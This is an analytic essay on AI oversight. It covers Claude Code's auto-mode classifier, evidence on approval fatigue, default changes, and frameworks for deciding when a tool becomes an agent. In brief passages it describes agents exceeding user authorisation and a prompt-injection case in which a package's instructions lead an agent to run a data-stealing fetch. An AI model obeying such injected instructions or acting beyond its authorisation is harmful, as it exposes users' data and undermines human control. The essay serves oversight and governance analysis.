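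Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. The classifier doesn't review edits inside the project. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

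A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

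The fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence that repeated prompting dulls attention. The low overall rate may not apply to real work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer might read a command for a live database more carefully. The test may also have favoured the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the user's request should be relatively easy to recognise.

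In March, Anthropic had reported a harder test of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what an employee had authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Saved rules produce the same error when they extend consent for one command to many others.

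Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm (on the scale of deleting rows from a production database) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the manual sessions may also have had broad allow-rules, in which case nobody saw a prompt for the harmful action.

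A better check doesn't guarantee less harm if the agent also does more. If the agent issues *N* commands, a share *d* of them is dangerous and the check catches a share *c*, the number of dangerous commands that get through is

*N* × *d* × (1 − *c*)

With the rates from the tester study, 1 − *c* falls from 0.864 to 0.11, so the agent could issue almost eight times as many commands before auto mode let through as many dangerous ones as the testers did. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets the agent work for hours, and reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. That is far less than an eightfold increase, though submitted changes are only a rough guide to the number of commands.

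The comparison also depends on the person approving the commands. Someone who catches more than 89% of dangerous commands does better than auto mode, and Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads (Willison, 2026). Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 such attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The latest models also resisted nearly all of the attacks in bypass mode, where the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.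 Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. Each command would look like ordinary work, but the program used to fetch the files would steal data.

### The change of default

In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) offered auto mode to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but they had to set a variable first. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* that the version released on 10 July removed this requirement, though sessions on those platforms still started in Manual mode.

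On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Enterprise and cloud platform customers were to follow within about a month, so that their administrators had time to review the change. A version released after 24 September made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

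According to Anthropic's documentation, anyone who had set a default other than auto mode kept it, although many were asked whether to switch. Administrators can fix a default for everyone or turn auto mode off. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Other users see a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode. In Manual mode, many prompts for shell commands now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

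Switching from auto mode back to Manual doesn't necessarily restore human approval. Auto mode suspends very broad allow-rules because they would otherwise keep the classifier from reviewing the most dangerous commands. The rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. If a developer once saved a rule allowing Python and then switches to Manual for a delicate job, the agent may run a script without a prompt to the developer or a review by the classifier.

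### Whose decision a default is

Anthropic made this change deliberately. It tested auto mode for months, published the results, gave a week's notice and let users opt out. It also said that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence suggests that the new default is safer for users who approve every request without checking it. Switching to auto mode also adds a check for users who had been using bypass mode, which had none.

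When auto mode became the default in Claude Code, the people whose systems this changed had not made the decision. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had chosen auto mode in June and knew what it did, but has a reservation about the change because a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

Suppose a small company approved Claude Code in July because a developer confirms each command, which made that confirmation part of the approved baseline. By September, the subscription and the company's code are the same, but a developer no longer confirms each command. Notice of the change appeared on the developers' screens, and the person who signed the approval may not use the product. By contrast, Garner Health, one of the customers that Anthropic describes, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through its central settings. Most of those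 employees probably had no say either, but somebody with authority over the system made the choice.

These two assessments are compatible because the tester study concerns harm, and safety and autonomy are different properties. Replacing the person who approves each step with a classifier increases the system's autonomy, even if the classifier is much better at the job. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which gives people fewer chances to steer it. Evidence that the new arrangement is safer is a good reason for the company to approve it, but doesn't show that the company has approved it.

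Smaller updates are even easier to miss. On 9 November, Anthropic (2026) changed how Claude Code treats "mods", add-ons that the agent can write for itself. In auto and bypass modes, mods now turn on without asking the user. Their own tool calls also raise no prompt, even where the user has written a rule requiring one, although rules that forbid an action still apply. Other updates tightened control. On 3 November, for example, Anthropic added a check before the agent sends the user's email address to the network. It also added a warning when a new scheduled task gets connectors (links to outside services) that the user did not ask for. Anthropic issued five sets of release notes between 3 and 10 November, and an owner would have needed to read them all to know how autonomous the system currently was.

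### Normalisation of deviance and function creep

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. An organisation departs from safe practice, no disaster follows, and people gradually come to see the departure as normal. Warning signs appear during this period, which is often long, but people misread or ignore them.

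Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, which usually goes well. They then relax or skip human oversight because it worked last time, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

If this is right, checks should weaken during quiet periods without any new evidence that weakening them is safe. The steady growth in allow-rules fits that prediction, but Anthropic doesn't report why people wrote the rules, so the growth could also reflect longer tasks or more experienced users. Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy in use addresses experience more directly. The drop in the testers' attention is different because it happened within single sessions, which are too short for an organisation's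 standards to shift.

Deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. The shuttle's engineers had a specification for the joints in its booster rockets, and they saw damage that the specification did not allow. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" breaks no rule, because the product offers the button. Someone who approves a harmless command without reading it gets no warning sign to misread. Rehberger's account also doesn't fit the change of default very well, since Anthropic tested the replacement before removing the prompts. It fits better where a company's policy requires a person to review every command, but staff have saved rules that let Python run without review.

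The theory is also hard to refute, because a year without a disaster may be part of the quiet period. Willison did set a deadline, predicting that coding agents would suffer a security disaster comparable to Challenger during 2026. In August he wrote that he hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

In the study of surveillance and data systems, function creep is the gradual expansion of a technology beyond its original purpose. A typical example is police starting to search toll records. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. The change is non-linear, even though it looks like a linear series of steps, so at some point the system becomes different in kind.

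On this account, people who examine each step will see only a small extension of the last one, and will later disagree about whether anything fundamental has changed. The helpdesk team might stop requiring approval for delivery updates, then for password resets, then for replies to complaints about late parcels. Each looks like one more category of routine mail, but eventually staff no longer answer customers at all. Koops also relates function creep to ratchet effects, in which a change is easier to make than to reverse. Saved allow-rules are likewise easier to add than to remove.

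The analogy is weaker when it comes to purpose, because Koops describes a change in what a system is for, whereas permissions can widen while the purpose stays the same. The helpdesk assistant still answers customers after change 7, and Claude Code with a rule for Python still writes software. Reviewers who check only whether the product serves its original purpose would find nothing wrong. "Imperceptibly" also poorly describes an announced default or a rule in a readable settings file, although the person who approved the system can miss either one.

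In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, because the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. Kornweitz objects that Koops's definition makes it look like an exception. The growth in allow-rules suggests that permissions also widen in normal operation. If so, a reviewer should expect a system's permissions to have widened since the last approval, even if the team has released nothing in that time.

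## Choosing the line between a tool and an agent

A reviewer must decide what counts as crossing the line from tool to agent before looking for it, and researchers disagree about this. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects the attributes that 21 scholarly works give to agentic AI, such as adaptability, complex goals and coordination with other agents, and finds that authors use different names for even a basic feature like memory. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) states the problem in its title. Under the main definitions, the helpdesk assistant crosses the line anywhere from release 0 to change 7, and some identify no crossing.

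### Yes-or-no definitions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. In the oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. A thermostat qualifies, and Release 0 may too, because the assistant takes in a ticket and puts a summary on an employee's screen. This definition can't help a reviewer detect gradual change if the system already met it before the first change.

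A narrower definition requires tools. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes an agent, in practice, as a language model with tools for performing operations in its environment. The helpdesk assistant gets its first tool, search, in change 1, but it isn't clear that searching counts as acting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues, lists fetching information from a website as an action, which would make the assistant an agent at change 1. A reviewer who counts only actions that alter something would choose change 3, when the assistant starts writing notes, or change 5, when its replies start reaching customers. On any of these readings, the assistant becomes an agent while a person still starts every run and sends every reply.

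If an agent is a model that runs tools in a loop towards a goal, the assistant becomes one at change 4. Reid and colleagues use the loop as their criterion, and Foster also requires memory. Foster's working definition has four parts: a goal (*G*), a generator of courses of action (Π), memory that persists across interactions (*M*), and an interface to an environment (*E*). It excludes a language model on its own, which keeps no memory, and a robot that follows a set path. The assistant has all four parts after change 4, but if the team had released the loop before the notes file, it would have become an agent only when the notes file was added. A reviewer who uses this definition therefore has to know what the system already contains, because the same release can turn one product into an agent but not another.

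The loop is easy to check, since a programmer can usually point to the lines of code that create it. But changes 6 and 7 would create a loop even without change 4, because a customer's answer can start a new run. That loop passes through the customer's mailbox, so a reviewer searching the code for a "while" statement would not find it.

A yes-or-no criterion also gives only one warning. The assistant already counts as an agent after change 4, so there is no second warning when it starts writing to customers unattended and causing refunds.

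### Graded scales

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. It names four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person stepping in. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were built or trained for a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or involve predictions about the distant future.

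Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system would do all of this from the topic alone, and the user could no longer specify which papers were relevant. They consider many factory robots autonomous but not agents, like the script that emails birthday greetings, because the robots affect only the product they are making.

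*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, takes a similar approach. It defines "agenticness" as how well a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. The components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. According to the paper, there is no clear line between agents and the language models of the time, and scaffolding increases agenticness. Web browsing, for example, helps with adaptability.

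The Knight First Amendment Institute essay measures only autonomy, by which of five roles the design leaves to the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and carries out the task. An approver responds only when the agent gets stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

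None of these works scores a product like the helpdesk assistant, so the table gives one plausible reading.

| Change | Characteristics of agency that increase | Components of agenticness that increase | Role of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 0: summaries | (starting point) | (starting point) | Operator |
| 1: search | Hardly any | Adaptability | Operator |
| 2: customer accounts | Hardly any | Environmental complexity | Operator |
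| 3: notes file | Long-term planning | Adaptability | Operator |
| 4: loop | Underspecification, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity, adaptability | Operator |
| 5: replies after a click | Hardly any | Environmental complexity | Approver |
| 6: routine replies without a click | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Observer for routine replies, approver for the rest |
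| 7: automatic start, weekly sample | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Observer |
| 8: delegation to the refunds assistant | Underspecification, directness of impact | Goal complexity, environmental complexity | Observer |

The first two scales don't define the point at which a tool becomes an agent, but a reviewer can derive one by adding a rule. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* describes threshold, intermediate and advanced levels on each of five dimensions, including autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. If an agent had to reach the threshold level on all five, the helpdesk assistant would probably become one at change 6, because autonomy is the last dimension on which it reaches that level. The same rule would exclude a system with wide powers but no memory.

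Adding the scores into a total can also hide important differences between systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and keep the four ratings separate as an "agentic profile". A driverless taxi does one kind of job with little supervision, while a chat model with tools does many kinds under closer supervision. The two might get the same total, though they need quite different oversight.

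The user roles do not separate tools from agents either, because the essay calls the systems at all five levels agents. A company could still draw its line at one of these levels. The system would then count as an agent from change 5 if the company chose "approver", or from change 7 if it chose "observer".

But the company would first have to settle who the user is. The essay defines the user as the person or AI that makes the initial request. After change 7, the customer's message starts the run and no employee makes a request, so the customer is arguably the user. A customer who answers the assistant's questions would then be more like a consultant than an observer. In change 8, the helpdesk assistant becomes the user of the refunds assistant. If the refunds assistant asks its user to approve a payment, the approver is the helpdesk assistant, not a human.

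The essay also proposes finding an agent's level by experiment. Testers choose a success threshold and have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If it falls short, they repeat the tasks while allowing approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. After change 5, the assistant would fail alone because nobody clicks "send", but succeed once staff could click, so it is at the approver level. After change 6, the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. The assistant would be at the observer level if they tested only delivery questions, but at the approver level if they included complaints, which still need a click.

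### Formal tests of agency

Under all these criteria, a person still has to judge whether the system has a goal. Some researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to replace that judgement with an experiment or a measurement.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes things that produce an outcome by luck, such as a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

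They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can step left or right. A quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that steps right gets it with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and a mouse that steps left gets it with probability 0.30. The test then works as follows.

1. The experimenter lists the variables (the mouse's step, its final position and whether it gets the cheese) and the rule that governs each.
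2. The experimenter changes one rule, for instance by putting the cheese on the right with probability 0.1, and lets the mouse learn about this over repeated trials.
3. If the mouse now tends to step left, its behaviour depends on that rule.
4. The experimenter disconnects the step from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does, and changes the rule again. If the mouse no longer responds, it had been adapting because of the effects, and its step counts as a decision.
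5. To separate the goal from the means, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process of a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because it no longer changes.

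A language model's network is also fixed once it is in use, but the text it receives can change. Suppose testers alter a copy of the help-article search so that product names return nothing and only product numbers work. After change 1, the assistant searches once, finds nothing and cannot try again. The notes file lets it record the failure and use numbers in the next session, and the loop lets it switch to numbers within the same run. The assistant would then cross the line at change 3 or 4, if the model makes good use of either. But if the testers mention the new behaviour in the tool's description, the assistant might cross it at change 1. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, whose scale of functional agency builds on this definition, counts a model's use of the conversation so far as the simplest kind of adaptation.

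Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions, including that the agents always choose the best available action and that the experimenter can set every rule at will. Neither assumption is realistic for a language model working in a company, so a result there would be evidence about whether the system is an agent, but not proof.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

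MEG<sub>G</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log π′(D | I<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/*n*<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, D is a decision, I<sub>D</sub> is the information available at that decision, and *n*<sub>D</sub> is the number of options. The symbol π′ is a model of how a system with goal G would behave. For each possible degree of success at G, the researchers take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the model assumes nothing beyond the goal. The formula uses whichever of these models best predicts the actual behaviour, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over π.

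In their example, a mouse can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

while random guessing scores log ½ ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random gets 0. One that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

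The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, from about 6.9 for ten choices between two options to about 13.9 for twenty. If the helpdesk team raised the cap on tool calls from ten to twenty, the assistant could score higher just by making more calls of the same kind, so a reviewer shouldn't compare raw scores across releases.

In a small simulated grid with a cliff to avoid, the score fell as the researchers made the behaviour more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because many routes then succeed and reaching the target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, since the simulated agent was heading for the nearest target squares. For a goal like "ticket closed", a high closure rate is poor evidence that the assistant was pursuing closure if customers stop writing after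 almost any reply.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the outcomes they choose to measure. Any fully predictable system can look perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so there is little point in scoring a chatbot against the text it writes. If researchers leave out the outcome a system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Calculating the score also requires trying various behaviours in the system's environment, which a company could do safely only in a test copy.

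Changes 6 and 7 might barely affect the result of either test. If staff click "send" on every draft without reading it, the assistant's drafts determine what customers receive just as much before change 6 as after it. Both tests assess agency, meaning whether behaviour aims at an outcome. A reviewer has to assess autonomy separately, by asking whether a person has to agree before the system acts.

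Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. Applying each condition requires a choice, and they call these four choices a reference frame.

An observer could draw the helpdesk assistant's boundary around the model alone, the model and its scaffolding, or both of these plus the refunds assistant. The source of a reply under change 5 might be the assistant that wrote it or the employee who sent it. Goals are even harder to determine, because an observer can describe even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive by one standard and not by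 another.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They mention one candidate, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating something as an agent makes sense when it is useful. Some answers are still better than others, since a reviewer who has fixed a frame can be wrong about the system. A company also has a practical reason to prefer some frames, because if it draws the boundary around the helpdesk team's own code, its review will leave out the refunds.

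### Drawing a line on a continuum

Hardly anyone would deny that the helpdesk assistant is an agent once it refunds customers at night without supervision, yet release 0 is not one and no single change seems big enough to make the difference. Concluding that the assistant never becomes an agent would repeat the reasoning of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which no amount of sand is a heap because one grain is not a heap and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one.

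The reasoning is persuasive because the word "agent" is vague, but it fails for more specific properties, such as whether a person has to click before a customer gets a reply. Change 6 removes that requirement for routine replies, and a reviewer can date the removal exactly without defining "agent".

A natural boundary, such as the freezing point of water, exists whether or not anybody needs it, whereas people draw a conventional boundary, such as a speed limit, for a purpose. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour can be justified even though driving does not suddenly become dangerous at 51, because drivers need to know what the rule is and a limit in that range makes accidents less severe.

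There is little evidence of a natural boundary between tools and agents. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through planning software, to systems that work out their actions as they run, and reserves the word "agency" for the far end without saying where it begins. Even the presence of a loop is a doubtful boundary, though it looks like the best candidate because a program either has one or doesn't. A loop capped at one call is the same as no loop, and raising the cap to two makes very little difference to what the assistant can do.

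Lines drawn by convention work well enough in other fields. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation. Engineers could have chosen four levels or ten, but the scale is useful because manufacturers and regulators can mean the same thing by "level 3".

Even a line set by convention needs a practical justification. Two reviewers with the same records should reach the same answer, and they are more likely to do so if the test is "can send mail without a click" than if it is "is highly autonomous". The line should also come before the harm that the company wants to prevent. If the company is worried about unattended messages, change 7 is too late. Change 1 would be too early, because every product with a search box would need a review, and reviewers who see mostly harmless cases may lose concentration, as Anthropic's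 testers did.

A line based on approval is also weak if people approve things without reading them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval to do so. The risks are similar if the approval is a formality. Drawing the line at change 6 assumes that staff reviewed the replies they approved under change 5, but they were approving routine ones unread, so the company may already have lost control of those. A reviewer who uses this line has to check whether people read what they approve.

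Since agency and autonomy can increase separately, a single line will tend to miss one of them. A company could instead review the helpdesk assistant when it first chooses its own sequence of actions (change 4), and again when it can first affect someone outside the company without a person approving the action (change 6). Legal definitions serve other purposes and may put the line elsewhere.

### Listing actions and affected people instead

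Change 8 lets the assistant cause payments, but it triggers neither of these reviews because the assistant is already past both lines. This is a good argument for the rival view that a reviewer should focus less on whether a system is an agent and more on what it can do, and to whom.

Zhu and Cai come close to this view, though they don't call classification unnecessary. They argue that ranking systems on a single scale of autonomy hides the factors that most affect usefulness and risk. For example, a narrow coding agent whose changes go through tests may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates somebody's account through the screen. They also distinguish the people a system affects from those who delegate authority to it. Affected people may never have agreed to anything, so they need their own ways to learn about a decision, contest it and get a remedy.

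After change 8, a list for the helpdesk assistant would include reading accounts, writing notes, sending mail and causing refunds. The people affected would be the customers, anyone else whose details appear in their accounts, and the refunds staff who have to answer for the payments. A reviewer using such a list would notice change 2, when the assistant gains access to private data, as well as change 8, while a reviewer who looked only for a loop would miss both.

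A list also covers systems that may never become agents. Suppose the company uses a model to flag customers as likely fraudsters, with one call per customer, no loop and no tools, and employees refuse refunds because of the flags. A person makes every decision, but a wrong flag can still cost a customer a refund. Chan and colleagues accept that automated decision-making can cause many of the same diffuse and long-term harms as more agentic systems.

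But a plain list of actions would miss changes 4, 6 and 7, which add no tools. It can also miss risks that arise from combining actions. Reading accounts and sending mail may each look acceptable, but together they let the system send one customer's details to another.

The reviewer could add columns for what triggers each action, who approves it and what the system remembers afterwards. These would fill most of the gaps, but they record much the same information as the criteria for agency and autonomy. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether anyone needs to draw a conclusion from that information.

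One reason to do so, Chan and colleagues argue, is that people who think AI systems cannot have agency will fail to recognise when they are giving up their own. The helpdesk company, for example, could keep an accurate list of every permission without ever asking whether its staff decide anything about a customer's ticket. Chan and colleagues also reject the objection that talk of AI agency lets developers escape responsibility, pointing out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

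## Listing what the system can do and inspecting its code

Nobody can apply a company's distinction between tools and agents without knowing what the system contains, so the first practical step is an inventory. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that a provider's basic compliance task is to list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than to classify its architecture. Their entry for a typical customer-service agent includes searching a knowledge base, retrieving order history, writing responses and processing refunds. The helpdesk assistant can bring about all of these after change 8.

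### Making the inventory

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. To detect gradual change, a reviewer also needs the entries in this table.

| Item | Where to look | What reviewers easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Function descriptions sent to the model; settings for extensions | New actions that a connected service adds in an update |
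| Credentials | Environment variables, key stores, and the systems that grant the rights | Keys inherited from a user or shared with another program |
| Data | What each tool returns, and whatever else its account can read | Text that outsiders wrote |
| Stored memory | Notes files, databases, any place the system can both write and read | Ticket comments, drafts, shared folders |
| Ways a run can start | Buttons, schedules, event triggers, interfaces for other programs | Answers to the system's own messages |
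| Stopping conditions | Caps and time limits in the loop, manual stop controls | Limits that start again with each run |
| Approvals | The code between a request and its execution; permission settings; saved rules | Modes and routes that skip the check |
| Delegates | Tools for passing on a task; the delegate's own inventory | The delegate's permissions, and its own delegates |

The team's own code shows only part of what the system can do. For example, it shows which account the lookup tool uses, but the database holds that account's rights.

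Connected services can also change. Many products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which an outside service offers its tools to a model. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. If the helpdesk assistant got its lookup tool from the database's supplier, the supplier could add an "edit address" function without the helpdesk team releasing anything.

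Reviewers are especially likely to miss a delegate's permissions, because another team usually keeps the records. If P<sub>A</sub> is the set of actions that system A can take with its own tools, and A can pass tasks to systems B<sub>1</sub> to B<sub>k</sub>, then the actions it can cause are at most

R(A) = P<sub>A</sub> ∪ R(B<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ R(B<sub>k</sub>)

The reviewer works out R for each delegate in the same way, until no new system appears. The result is an upper limit, since a delegate may refuse some requests, but it is the safer assumption until somebody has checked which requests are refused. For the helpdesk assistant, R includes payments, and also changes to customers' bank details if the refunds assistant can make them.

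A reviewer can check the list by working backwards from the most serious effects. The payment system records which accounts may issue refunds, including the refunds assistant's. The reviewer can then look up which programs can send tasks to the refunds assistant and find the helpdesk assistant. A reviewer who started from the helpdesk assistant's tool list would find only "pass on a task".

The entry for stopping conditions should also cover work the system has already handed to other services. OpenAI points out that ending a task may not invalidate an access token that another service already holds, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work under way. Switching off the helpdesk assistant might not cancel a refund it requested a minute earlier.

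### What developers disclose

A company that buys a product usually can't read its code, so the inventory has to start from the supplier's documentation. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public information on 30 widely used agents to fill in 45 fields for each, including tools, memory, approvals and ways to stop the agent. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation (56%). A buyer can often find out which tools a product has, but is less likely to learn whether anyone tested it with those tools. Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

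Several of the findings are directly relevant to the inventory. Six of the agents, all platforms for automating business tasks, can start a run in response to an event such as a new email or a database change, with no person involved. Twenty agents have documented controls for pausing or stopping them, but the researchers found none for four agents that act autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

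HubSpot's Breeze, one of these business platforms, is an example of why a demonstration is a poor basis for approving a system. The customer builds an agent by filling in templates, and the agent's actions require approval by default. But once deployed, an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues place Breeze at the first three of the five user roles from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay while the customer is designing an agent, and at the last, observer, once the agent runs on automatic triggers.

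The index is based on documentation rather than tests of the products. "None found" means that the researchers found no public information about a control, so the control may still exist. Even for open-source agents, they read the documentation and not the code, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The entries describe the products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The Claude Code entry lists the user's permission as a requirement for running shell commands and editing files, but most new sessions no longer start with that requirement.

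The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered more systems in less depth, with 67 systems and 33 fields for each. Casper, Bailey and colleagues noted that many supposedly agentic customer-service systems did not meet their criteria. They left out IBM's watsonx, for instance, because it had no meaningfully higher degree of agency than the ChatGPT of the time. A year later, watsonx is one of the 30 agents in the new edition. The product line may have changed from a tool to an agent, but the criteria also changed between editions, and the two entries may refer to different products under the same brand.

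### Reading autonomy from the code

A reviewer with access to the code can look beyond the documentation. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose grading a system's autonomy from its scaffolding, without running the system. They developed the method for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more model-driven processes (AutoGen calls them agents) that use tools and exchange messages. The method grades five attributes: two determine the system's possible impact (actions and environment), and three concern oversight (orchestration, human in the loop and observability). Each attribute has three levels, and the table shows in brackets the settings to look for at each level.

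| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (code execution set to "false") | Preconfigured tools (code execution set to "false", with an instruction to execute functions) | Anything that code can do (code execution not set to "false") |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (container on, no browser configured) | Protected from changing the machine it runs on (container on, browser configured) | Open access to the internet and the machine (container off) |
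| Orchestration | Interactions in a fixed order (limit of one round or reply, or function never called) | Flexible but finite (limit above one) | Unbounded (no limit set) |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user (input mode "always") | Agents consult the user about when to stop ("terminate", or a mixture of modes) | Agents never consult the user ("never") |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (display configured) | Logs (caching, logging or tracing in use) | No logs |

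The container is Docker, a program that isolates software from the rest of the computer. "Memory" in the environment row means the computer's working memory, not notes that the system keeps between sessions.

Suppose an AutoGen application has code execution set to "false" and an instruction to execute functions. It runs in a container with no browser, allows up to ten rounds, asks the user only whether to stop, and keeps logs. This puts it at the lower level for environment and the middle level for everything else. If a developer deletes the line that turns off code execution, the application moves to the highest level for actions. Deleting the limit on rounds would move it to the highest level for orchestration. A reviewer therefore has to look for missing settings as well as existing ones.

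Even when the setting for human input shows a person in the loop, that person may not oversee the parts that act, because AutoGen allows one agent to talk to the user while it runs many others that never do. The three levels are also coarse. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions come before the approval.

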